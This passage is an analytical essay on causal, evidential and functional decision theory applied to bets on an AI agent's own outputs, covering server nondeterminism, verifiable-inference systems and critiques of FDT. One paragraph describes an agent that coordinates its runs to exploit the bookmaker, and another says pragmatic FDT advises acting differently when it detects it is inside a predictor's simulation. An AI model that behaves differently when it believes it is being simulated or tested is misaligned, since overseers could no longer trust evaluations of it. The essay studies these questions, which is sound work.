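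Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a busy server. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs that should have given identical logits but differed in one of four ways: whether the server processed a prompt alone or with others, read it whole or in pieces, generated a text or read the same text as input, or computed everything afresh or reused stored results from an earlier request. The table gives the number of pairs that matched in every bit for the model Gemma3-4B. vLLM is another widely used serving program. For the two repeatable modes, the table uses the results with the Triton version of the attention operation.

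| Software | Alone or with others | Whole or in pieces | Generated or read | Fresh or reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched every pair on Llama3.1-8B, so a referee can't assume that a mode that works for one model will work for another. A mismatch means at least one bit of the logits differed, which doesn't necessarily change the top token. Vosti, the team's own program, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs that its output does not depend on these variations. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more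 slowly than the standard software.

All these guarantees hold for one fixed combination of hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or the type of GPUs can also change replies at temperature 0. The referee's second machine must therefore match the first closely. Even then, a repeatable output can be incorrect. Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that always returns zeros, whatever the model would have computed.

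### How much noise the bet tolerates

Suppose the server isn't perfectly repeatable, and the referee settles the bet by the rerun's result. Let r be the rerun agreement, the probability that the rerun gives the same decision as the live run, and suppose for now that r is the same for both bets.

If the agent takes Bet 2, the rerun returns Bet 2 with probability r and the agent wins $1. Otherwise, it loses $10. If it takes Bet 1, it loses $1 when the rerun agrees and wins $10 when it doesn't. An EDT agent therefore calculates

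Bet 2: 1·r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10

Bet 1: 10(1 − r) − 1·r = 10 − 11r

Bet 2 is better if 11r − 10 > 10 − 11r, which means that r must be greater than 10/11, or about 0.909.

| r | Value of Bet 2 | Value of Bet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 0.99 | +$0.89 | −$0.89 |
| 0.95 | +$0.45 | −$0.45 |
| 10/11 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.90 | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| 0.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |

The live run has no effect on the rerun, so the CDT calculation doesn't involve r and still makes Bet 1 $9 better. The CDT agent loses money on average if r is above 10/11. If r is lower, the agent makes money on average, and EDT recommends Bet 1 too. An FDT agent gets the same two formulas as the EDT agent if r is the chance that the rerun returns what the agent's function returned.

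Accepting Simone's bet wins $10,000 if the sealed snapshot yields "refuse" and loses $10 otherwise, so the bet works only with much less noise. The expected value of accepting is 10,000(1 − r) − 10r dollars, which is positive unless r is above about 0.999. A bookmaker who offers this bet on a server that changes one decision in 500 will, on average, lose money to agents that accept.

The two thresholds also determine how much testing the parties need. If r were only 10/11, 32 independent pairs of runs would all agree less than 5% of the time, so 32 agreeing pairs are decent evidence that the standard table works as intended. Simone's bet would need about 3,000 agreeing pairs. The parties should test the actual offer, because rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied, so an agent that barely prefers one bet will have a lower r than one with a clear preference.

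A high overall rate of agreement does not guarantee that EDT recommends Bet 2, because the agent's choice also has to be evidence about the rerun. Suppose that server load makes each run return Bet 2 with probability q, independently of the other runs, and that the agent knows q. The rerun then returns Bet 2 with probability q whichever bet the agent takes, so the agent's choice is not evidence about the rerun, and EDT recommends Bet 1, as CDT does.

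In the Feynman replies, two randomly chosen runs agree on "Queens" or "New York City" with probability 0.992² + 0.008², or about 98.4%. But a run that wrote "New York City" would match a second run only 0.8% of the time. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of agreement after Bet 1 and Bet 2, an EDT agent should take Bet 2 only if r₁ + r₂ is greater than 20/11, or about 1.82. For the Feynman replies, the sum is 0.992 + 0.008, which is exactly 1.

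Both chances can be high when the agent doesn't know which bet its snapshot usually returns. Suppose the agent thinks two cases are equally likely: 99% of its runs return Bet 1, or 99% return Bet 2. Taking either bet is then strong evidence that the snapshot usually returns that bet, and the agent should expect the rerun to return the same bet with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Bet 2 is then worth about 78 cents.

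### Decisions and transcripts

The referee should compare decisions and ignore the rest of the text. Suppose two runs agree on each token with probability 0.999, provided they have agreed so far. The chance that they produce the same 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 10/11, the probability of agreement on each token would have to be about 0.9999.

In the Feynman test, no reply appeared in more than 7.8% of runs, so the chance that two runs matched exactly was at most 7.8%. A referee who required identical transcripts would therefore declare most reruns failures, even though the runs agreed on the birthplace, the only point at issue, 98.4% of the time.

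The two kinds of agreement are still connected when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models to different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. A bookmaker who wants a high r could ask the agent to name its bet in the first word of its reply. This would make the bet easier to settle, but it would test a model that had no chance to reason about the offer first.

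### Who holds the facts

Counting the noise as part of the problem, a counterparty needs more than the four items of the snapshot. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for checkable model runs, treats the output as a function of the model, the hardware architecture, the prompt, the seed and the decoding settings. An agent that searches the web or runs programs also needs a record of what those tools returned. Different people hold these items for open and closed models:

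| Item | Open model on one's own machine | Closed model on a provider's server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who downloads them | Provider |
| Software version, number format and GPUs | Operator | Provider |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Operator | The customer for its own part, the provider for any hidden part |
| Tool results | Operator, if logged | Whoever runs the tool |
| Seed | Operator | Provider, unless the customer can set it |
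| Batch and reuse of stored results | Operator | Provider |

A researcher who runs an open model can therefore be the bookmaker, the referee or both. With a closed model, only the provider can carry out the rerun. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that customers of such models can't verify which model ran, its numerical precision, its hidden prompt or its reasoning budget. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that services also tend to withhold the internal values of a run, which many auditing methods require. If a provider sold the bet to its own customers' agents, it would also be the only party able to determine who had won.

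Open weights don't solve the problem if someone else hosts the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A provider can save money by storing the weights at lower precision or by substituting a smaller model, and the customer still sees the same model name. Settling the bet by rerunning the official weights would then test a different agent from the one that accepted it.

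### Hashes, reruns and proofs

A published hash of the weight file doesn't show that the server used the file, so the parties also need a check on the run itself.

If the referee holds the weights, it can rerun the request. In EigenAI disputes, other parties repeat the run and compare the outputs, which works only if every honest run gives the same bits. *DiFR* (2025) tolerates some noise. The referee replays the reply with the same seed and measures how far its tokens depart from those the trusted software would choose. With 300 tokens, this separates a normal model from one compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). This is a good way to catch a provider who has switched models, but less useful for deciding a close bet, because a check that allows small rounding differences has to accept either answer when "Bet 1" and "Bet 2" are nearly tied.

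A cryptographic proof doesn't require the referee to hold the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and later supplies a file showing that the committed model produces a given output from a given input. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, it is computationally infeasible to produce a false proof that passes the check.

Such proofs were very slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B with an earlier system, zkLLM. The paper's own method records all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking these values takes about 12 milliseconds, but it is only a spot check. The earlier system VerInf needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens for the far larger Llama 4 Maverick, according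 to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (Qwen2.5-32B) |
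| Cost relative to an ordinary run | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the speed, size and cost figures for FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) gives the figures for Sable and compares the two systems. The cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient.

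FlashProve's default proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after the given text. That is enough for the sealed bet if the agent answers with one token at temperature 0. Because the proof hides the weights, it could also work for a closed model. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random draws and where the model stopped, so it suits an agent that reasons before choosing. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

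Sable also derives the seed partly from a number that the customer supplies. At any temperature above 0, a provider who chose the seed alone could try several in advance and seal one that makes the agent take the losing side of the bet.

Both systems remove rounding noise by replacing the floating-point model with one that uses only whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. The replacement is a slightly different agent. On ordinary text, Sable's top token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top token differs from its original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's top choice at every token.

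These rates are close to 10/11, the threshold for the standard table. If a one-token decision matched as often as an average token, r would be 0.863 for Sable and 0.906 or 0.932 for FlashProve, and only the last of these exceeds the threshold. A model with a clear preference between the bets would probably match more often. Still, it is safer to use the whole-number version as the agent from the start, so that the proof concerns the same function that accepted the bet. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is low enough for a bet with a $1 prize.

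## A bet on what an earlier run of the same program returned

A referee can run the program before the bet instead of rerunning it afterward. Suppose the referee ran the agent's snapshot on a separate machine yesterday and logged its answer. Today the referee runs the snapshot again, and the agent chooses between Bet 1 and Bet 2 with the payoffs of the standard table. P is now the statement that the logged answer is "Bet 2", and the referee settles the bet by checking the log. Only today's choice wins or loses money, so today's run is called the paid run and yesterday's the logged run.

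In the sealed bet, P was a claim about what the snapshot yields, and a critic could object that this is just what the agent is about to do. Here P is about a log entry that already exists. If a power cut stopped the paid run, P would still be true or false, and anyone could check by opening the log. If a technician changed the paid run's output, the entry would stay the same. A defender of CDT therefore can't say that P is really about the present act and so under the agent's control.

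The two runs need the same input, so the referee can't write "an earlier run has finished" in the offer, because that would be false in the earlier run. The offer can explain that the referee runs the program twice on this message, logs the earlier answer and pays out on the later one. The agent then can't tell which run it is. We saw that this can lead a CDT agent to take Bet 2 if it wants the other run to make money. To avoid this, we assume that each run cares only about money paid for its own choice. The earlier run then has nothing at stake, so the possibility of being the earlier run favors neither bet.

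A CDT agent treats the log as fixed. If p is its credence that the log reads "Bet 2", it values Bet 1 at 11p − 1 and Bet 2 at 11p − 10, as before, so it takes Bet 1. The logged run also took Bet 1, so the agent loses $1. An EDT agent treats its choice as conclusive evidence of what the log reads, so it takes Bet 2 and wins $1. An FDT agent also takes Bet 2 and wins $1, because it supposes that both runs return whatever the function returns.

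Bet 1 is appealing here. A friend of the agent who has read the log would like it to take Bet 1 whatever the entry is, because that leaves it $9 better off. But the friend also knows what the agent is about to do. If the entry is "Bet 2", the agent will take Bet 2 unless the machine malfunctions.

If the friend tells the agent what the log contains, the paid run can return something different from the logged run without any fault, because the logged run never received that message. All three theories then recommend Bet 1, since the agent knows whether P is true and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way. An FDT agent whose logged run returned "Bet 2" would win $10, so the bookmaker has to keep the log's contents from the agent.

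### Two runs of one function

FDT's verdict relies on subjunctive dependence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the behaviors of two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both systems compute it. They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down its answer, the note depends on the answer both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

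Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, notes that this explanation isn't a strict definition, and reconstructs one. On his version, B subjunctively depends on A in any of three situations:

- A and B are physical events, and A causes B.
- A states what the agent's decision function returns on some input, and B follows logically from A.
- A states what the function returns, and B is the agent's resulting act.

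The log meets this definition because what the logged run returned follows from what the function returns, and that run caused the referee's entry, as with the scribe's note.

The two runs also have a common cause, since the same file produced both answers. The lesion in the smoking problem is a common cause too, yet under FDT the agent should ignore the correlation it creates between smoking and cancer. The cases supposedly differ because the logged run computes the agent's decision and the lesion does not. The soundness of FDT's recommendations therefore depends on the distinction between computing the same function and merely being correlated with its output.

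The main argument for taking the logged run into account comes from a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, the twins are a deterministic AI system and its copy, which run far apart on exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. A CDT agent takes the $1,000, because it can't affect the copy and is $1,000 richer whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000, when each would have received $1,000,000 if both had sent the money.

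Carlsmith points out that, unless a computer malfunctions, the twins can't act differently. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, and they would not win a prize of ten million dollars for making the boards differ. An agent that gives weight to outcomes in which only one twin sends the money therefore misjudges its options. If it is 99% confident that its twin will keep the $1,000, CDT values sending the money at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, although a twin that sends the money always receives $1,000,000. Similarly, in the log bet, if p is 0.01, a CDT agent values Bet 2 at −$9.89, although every run that takes Bet 2 wins $1.

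In Barnett's version, the twin has already chosen by the time the agent decides, as the logged run has. He also reports David Lewis's argument that such a case is Newcomb's problem, since a prediction requires only some process that indicates what the agent will do, and a replica in the same situation is one.

Carlsmith describes the agent as controlling what its distant copy writes, and finds this deeply strange. Soares replies in *Notes on Can you control the past* that it seems strange because "you" is taken to mean one particular machine. He argues that if an algorithm has many instances, there is no further fact about which one is really you. On that view, the algorithm determines both answers, and neither run affects the other. This makes FDT's verdict less mysterious, although the instances still differ in a bet because only one of them gets paid.

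The twin argument is stronger against CDT than for FDT. It rules out outcomes in which the two runs differ because those outcomes are impossible. But if the program returns Bet 1, it is equally impossible for both runs to return Bet 2. The agent can still consider that outcome because it hasn't yet worked out what it will do, whereas it already knows that the two answers match. This difference lies in the agent's evidence, so an EDT agent can use it without any theory of functions.

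### Supposing that the function returned something else

An FDT agent whose function returns Bet 2 has to consider what would have happened if the function had returned Bet 1. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that we have no good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose one in a proof by contradiction, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasons the same way, supposing that its function returned Bet 1 implies both that the log contains "Bet 1" and that it contains "Bet 2". Barnett adds that one could then "prove" that any act has an arbitrarily high utility, so FDT could recommend anything.

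Schwarz also asks how much else should change along with the supposed output. The same function may also give an answer to a slightly different problem. If that answer changes too, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. If it stays the same, someone has to explain what makes the two problems different.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people reason comfortably about unproved claims such as the twin prime conjecture, even though either the claim or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. For the log of an identical run, the answer is fairly obvious. But an agent also needs to know what to suppose about the log of a similar program, and the twin prime example doesn't help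 with that. Levinstein and Soares accept in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that fully specifying FDT will require a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

Even with such a theory, Schwarz would reject FDT's verdict about twins. In his見 view, a prisoner facing her own clone should confess, although they would each serve one year if both stayed silent and five if both confessed. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz suggests that if we want agents that cooperate, we should give them different goals. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own wants to minimize their combined sentence. If the clone stays silent, the prisoner's silence makes the total two years instead of ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. CDT therefore recommends silence unless she is certain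 that the clone will confess.

That remedy doesn't work for the log bet. The logged run has no money at stake, so caring about it doesn't make Bet 2 any better. The bookmaker is the only other party with money at stake, and its losses are the agent's winnings, so a CDT agent that cared about the bookmaker as much as about itself would be indifferent between the bets.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents generally do better. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent who already exists and declines. The father's decision is like an earlier run whose result the son already knows,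 so the case resembles one in which an agent has read the log of an earlier run. But father and son are supposed to face exactly the same problem, whereas an agent that has read the log faces a new one.

### Whether two devices run the same algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about whether two devices compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the sign marks positive numbers there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the physical devices don't determine which description is correct, and that the choice between them is arbitrary.

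He adds that a loose standard of sameness would count too many systems as running the agent's algorithm. If we could match physical states to computational states freely enough, some part of the US economy might qualify. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different choice.

The objection is weak when the log comes from the same snapshot. The written machine rules define the outputs, and the referee needs a rule for reading the log to settle the bet. If yesterday's machine printed 0 to mean "Bet 1" and today's prints 1, the referee has to know that. The objection becomes serious when a different program writes the log, since two programs can give the same answer to this offer and different answers to almost everything else.

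MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting someone don't involve running their algorithm. For example, a predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, so it would agree with CDT in most versions of Newcomb's problem. He also describes a series of predictors that changes gradually from a simple physical process like the lesion to a full model of the agent. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible.

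### Requiring a mapping that someone can test

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to avoid the question of when two algorithms are really the same. It asks instead whether the agent can find and test a translation between its own decision process and some other process. Let f be the agent's decision function, g the other process, and φ a reversible relabeling of inputs and outputs. The two match if

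g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that the mapping covers. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign convention of the answer. A mapping can also be partial. Two programs may match only in how they respond to this particular bet, and for this bet that is enough. The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and the expected value of that act. This is the baseline.
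2. It looks for mappings that are probably true. Two copies of a file are an easy case. For a different program, the agent can feed both processes many inputs and search for one on which they disagree. For a supposed predictor, it can check past forecasts and run randomized trials.
3. For each mapping, it finds the response that would be best if the other process followed along. It weights the result by the probability that the mapping is true, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as in the baseline.
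4. It adopts the best mapping if that beats the baseline. Otherwise, it does what CDT recommends.

In the log bet, the mapping pairs each answer with itself, but step 4 can still give the wrong result. If p is one half, the baseline value of Bet 1 is 11 × 0.5 − 1 = $4.50, while Bet 2 can never pay more than $1. Read literally, step 4 then rejects the mapping even if the agent is certain of it, so the agent takes Bet 1 and loses $1. The mapping can beat the baseline only if p is below 2/11, or about 18%.

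The baseline is too high because it includes a chance of winning $10 that the mapping rules out. The obvious repair is to use the mapping when valuing both bets. If m is the probability that it holds, the values are

Bet 2: m · 1 + (1 − m)(11p − 10)

Bet 1: m · (−1) + (1 − m)(11p − 1)

Bet 2 is better by 2m − 9(1 − m) = 11m − 9. The agent should therefore take it if m is greater than 9/11, or about 0.82, whatever p is.

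This partly answers MacAskill. Nobody has a testable mapping between an agent and the US economy, so the agent can ignore that possibility. The advice still switches from one bet to the other at some value of m, but the advantage of Bet 2 falls smoothly from $2 to −$9 as m falls from 1 to 0. The two bets are equally good at the switch, so a tiny change in the predictor there only slightly changes what is at stake.

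It is harder to explain why a reliable correlation shouldn't count as a mapping. The proposal excludes a gene correlated with taking both boxes because we would need to see the gene change with the agent's decision, but yesterday's log doesn't change with today's decision either. A fairer test would be to edit the agent's file and run both processes again. An edit that reverses the agent's answer will also reverse the other run's answer, but it won't change a gene or a nationality. This test relies on counterfactuals about the agent's code, which matter more in bets about which weights it is running.

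### Logs from other sources

EDT and FDT give the same advice unless the log is also correlated with the agent's choice for some reason that FDT ignores. Suppose the log is independent of the choice whenever the mapping fails. The chances of a match after Bet 1 and after Bet 2 then add up to 1 + m. On a noisy server, EDT recommends Bet 2 only if those chances add up to more than 20/11, so m must exceed 9/11, as it must for FDT.

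Suppose both runs use the same weights, but the logged run's prompt contained yesterday's date and the paid run's contains today's. Determinism no longer guarantees that their answers match, but the referee can measure how often the date changes the answer. If it almost never does, an EDT agent takes Bet 2 because of the high match rate. An FDT agent can make the same choice by treating both answers as outputs of one function that ignores dates, although Schwarz's question about where one problem ends applies here.

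A difference between the two runs' prompts is a much bigger problem for the bookmaker if it tells each run its role. If the agent wants the paid run to make money, even CDT recommends that the logged run return "Bet 2", because that causes the log entry to read "Bet 2". The paid run, relying on this, takes Bet 1 and wins $10. EDT and FDT support the same plan. Pragmatic FDT gives similar advice in Newcomb's problem: an agent that can detect when it is inside the predictor's simulation should take one box there and both in reality.

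**A smaller model that imitates the agent.** Suppose the referee trains a small model on records of the agent's past choices, shows it the offer and logs its answer. In tests, its answer matches the agent's 95% of the time, whichever bet the agent takes. Further tests with reworded offers suggest a 60% chance that the small model reproduces the agent's comparison of the two bets, in which case it always matches. Otherwise it relies on superficial features of the wording and matches 87.5% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.95.

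An EDT agent uses the overall rate. Bet 2 is then worth $0.45 and Bet 1 −$0.45, the same as with a rerun agreement of 0.95, so the agent takes Bet 2.

An FDT agent that supposes a different output changes the log only in the cases where the small model reproduces its reasoning. The wording of the offer stays the same, like the color of the calculator in Tokyo. Suppose the agent expects to take Bet 1. If it imagines returning Bet 2 instead, there is a 60% chance that the log follows and it wins $1. In the other 40% of cases, the log stays as it was, and reads "Bet 2" only 12.5% of the time. Bet 2 is then worth

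0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × (0.125 × $1 − 0.875 × $10) = −$2.85

The table compares the three theories for an agent that expects to take Bet 1 but trusts the 95% figure for either choice:

| Theory | Value of Bet 1 | Value of Bet 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$0.45 | −$9.45 | Bet 1 |
| FDT | −$0.45 | −$2.85 | Bet 1 |
| EDT | −$0.45 | +$0.45 | Bet 2 |

The FDT agent therefore loses an average of 45 cents per bet, like the CDT agent, while the EDT agent wins 45 cents. This supports MacAskill's complaint that FDT gives up the winning choice when the predictor is good but partly relies on correlations. An FDT agent can reply, as a CDT agent would, that switching to Bet 2 wouldn't have changed the offer's wording. But that reply makes it harder to recommend FDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer.

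**A statistic about the maker's models.** Suppose there are two AI companies, A and B. When offered these bets, 95% of A's models take Bet 1 and 95% of B's take Bet 2. The referee looks up which company made the agent and logs the usual choice of that company's models. If the agent doesn't know its maker and thinks the two equally likely, taking Bet 2 is evidence that B made it. EDT therefore values Bet 2 at $0.45 again and recommends it. FDT holds the maker fixed and recommends Bet 1, unless the agent has reason to think that the company's models share its way of deciding. In that case, the company's record partly reflects the agent's own function, and some of the correlation should count towards m.

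This disagreement disappears if the agent's system prompt names its maker. The agent then knows what the log contains, and its choice provides no further evidence, so EDT also recommends Bet 1. An agent from company B wins $10, and one from company A loses $1. But the bookmaker can't rely on the old statistic for long. Once company B's models learn to choose Bet 1, a referee who updates the record will start writing "Bet 1" in their logs too.

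## A bet on which weights the agent is running

Who made a model is a fact about where the agent came from, and FDT holds it fixed. The weights are harder to classify, because they help define the function that the agent computes. Applying FDT to a bet on the weights therefore requires specifying what would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise.

Suppose a company has published two checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training), A and B. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one, loads it, and registers its hash. The program then receives the offer, with the payoffs in the standard table. P is now the statement that the registered hash is B's. The referee settles the bet by comparing the registered hash with the published hashes of A and B. Nobody has to rerun the program, so rounding errors can't affect whether P is true.

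On this offer, A returns Bet 1 and B returns Bet 2. The agent knows this because the referee wrote it into the offer and then ran both files on the finished text to confirm it. But the agent doesn't know which file it is running. This ignorance is realistic, since a language model receives text and doesn't automatically get a description of its own weights. The files might choose differently because, for example, the company trained A to follow CDT and B to follow EDT.

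A CDT agent treats the registered hash as fixed and gives P a credence of one half whichever bet it considers. Bet 1 is then worth 11 × ½ − 1 = $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth 11 × ½ − 10 = −$4.50, so it takes Bet 1. An EDT agent reasons that if it takes Bet 1, it must be running A, so P is false and it loses $1. If it takes Bet 2, it must be running B, so P is true and it wins $1. It therefore takes Bet 2.

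The agent therefore loses $1 when the coin picks A and wins $1 when it picks B, so the bookmaker breaks even over many tosses. A CDT agent would object that B could have won $10 by taking Bet 1, which pays out whenever the referee has loaded B. An EDT agent would reply that B never takes Bet 1.

### Two ways to suppose a different output

An FDT agent has to consider what would be true if its decision function returned Bet 2. If the agent is running A, that output conflicts with a fact about what A computes, so something besides the output also has to be different in the imagined case.

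The agent can keep the file fixed and imagine that A, with exactly the weights it has, returned Bet 2. This is a logical counterfactual. The hash depends on the weights and not on the output, so it stays the same, and FDT recommends the same bet as CDT.

Alternatively, the agent can hold the mathematical facts fixed and suppose that it is running a different file. A can't return Bet 2, so if the agent had returned Bet 2, it would have been running B. This is the idea behind policy-dependent source code. On this approach, the hash varies with the output, and FDT gives the same recommendation as EDT.

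| | Value of Bet 1 | Value of Bet 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | +$4.50 | −$4.50 | Bet 1 |
| FDT, same file with a different output | +$4.50 | −$4.50 | Bet 1 |
| FDT, different file | −$1 | +$1 | Bet 2 |
| EDT | −$1 | +$1 | Bet 2 |

The bet on an earlier run didn't raise this problem. The log would have been different if one file had produced both answers and had returned something else, or if the referee had used another file for both runs.

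Yudkowsky and Soares keep the function fixed. They consider a variant, FDT′, in which the agent imagines running each of a list of other functions and copies the one that would do best. They reject it because it still requires the agent to suppose something impossible. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modeled the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines running another function, f, and wants the prediction to match, it has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d behaved like f.

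This objection seems weak when the predictor reads whatever code someone has installed. The agent could have been running different code, and the predictor would then have read that code instead. The objection is even weaker in the checkpoint bet, where nobody predicts anything and the referee registers the file it has loaded.

### The case for letting the code vary

The argument for policy-dependent source code starts with a robot that learns its own code, A. The robot can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed before choosing, and the simulation returns X. Yet when it chose, the robot thought it could do Y. If it was right, there should be a possible situation in which it does Y. But if the robot still runs A in that situation, reasoning about the situation eventually leads to a contradiction, because anyone in it could run A on the same observations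 and get X.

Proponents of policy-dependent source code think the mistake is to assume that the robot would still have seen code A. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible series of observations, and no program can implement two different policies. If the robot had done Y after those observations, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, so it would not have read that its code was A. On this view, imagining that the robot does Y means imagining that it has different code, which involves no contradiction.

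As a result, what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it would do afterward. We normally assume that an observation can depend only on earlier acts, but proponents accept that this assumption fails when an agent learns about its own code. They don't need to posit signals that travel back in time, because if the code had been different, something earlier would have led the programmers to write it differently. In the checkpoint bet, the coin would simply have landed the other way.

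Counterfactual nonrealism also avoids impossible situations, by denying that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, an agent that hasn't yet worked out its choice can still rely on conditionals such as "if I take Bet 2, I am running B". This also favors Bet 2. But these conditionals are useful only to someone who doesn't know what the agent will choose. An observer who has seen the registered hash knows that A is running and will take Bet 1. For that observer, every conditional that begins "if it takes Bet 2" is trivially true, so such conditionals can't help the observer judge whether the agent chose well.

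The blog post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes replacing the impossible supposition that f returned b with a consistent one. We look for a similar function f′ that does return b, and substitute it wherever f occurs, including in any predictor. If only one act is consistent with what the agent knows, the agent first has to set some of that knowledge aside. In the checkpoint bet it doesn't have to set anything aside, because what it knows is consistent both with running A and taking Bet 1 and with running B and taking Bet 2. The post advises picking the best of the consistent possibilities, which here is Bet 2.

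However, the choice of f′ can reverse this result. Proponents of policy-dependent source code concede that a different output doesn't settle which other program the agent would have had. One suggestion, based on Pearl's causal models, is to change as little as possible. If the agent is running A, the smallest change that yields Bet 2 might be a file A′ that differs from A only in how it handles this offer. The hash of A′ isn't B's, so P is false and Bet 2 loses $10. Likewise, a file B′ that differs from B only in taking Bet 1 has a new hash, so P is false and Bet 1 loses $1. With a credence of one half in each file, the agent gets

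Bet 1: ½ × (−$1) + ½ × (−$1) = −$1

Bet 2: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $1 = −$4.50

and takes Bet 1. Policy-dependent source code therefore leads to EDT's choice only if the agent restricts the alternatives to A and B. That restriction is reasonable here, because the coin decided between those two files and nobody made an A′. Most agents have no such list.

### Whether the alternative worlds are too different

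Without a list, the agent may have to imagine a world very unlike its own. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid $10. Its program will go left again. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a program that goes right despite this record. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where the record is a rare fluke and right usually pays $100. The agent then compares $10 in the actual world with $100 in the imaginary one, and goes right.

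The critic who raised this objection also sketched a more detailed version. Suppose there are programs with built-in exceptions, where exception number n goes right once it has had at least n turns and has gone right on at most 1/n of them. Suppose also that a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are far richer than ours. By about n = 10, the agent can expect to find an exception that is in a rich world. Whenever its share of right turns falls to about 10%, going right would suggest that it is the program in the rich world, so it goes right again and never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time.

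The reply is that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. If a program that supposedly maximizes money goes right, there are three possible explanations: right pays the most, the program maximizes something else, or it doesn't maximize anything. An agent that holds its code fixed has to accept the first, even though everything it has observed counts against it and either of the others is easier to believe. On this view, an agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to discover that it was never a pure maximizer.

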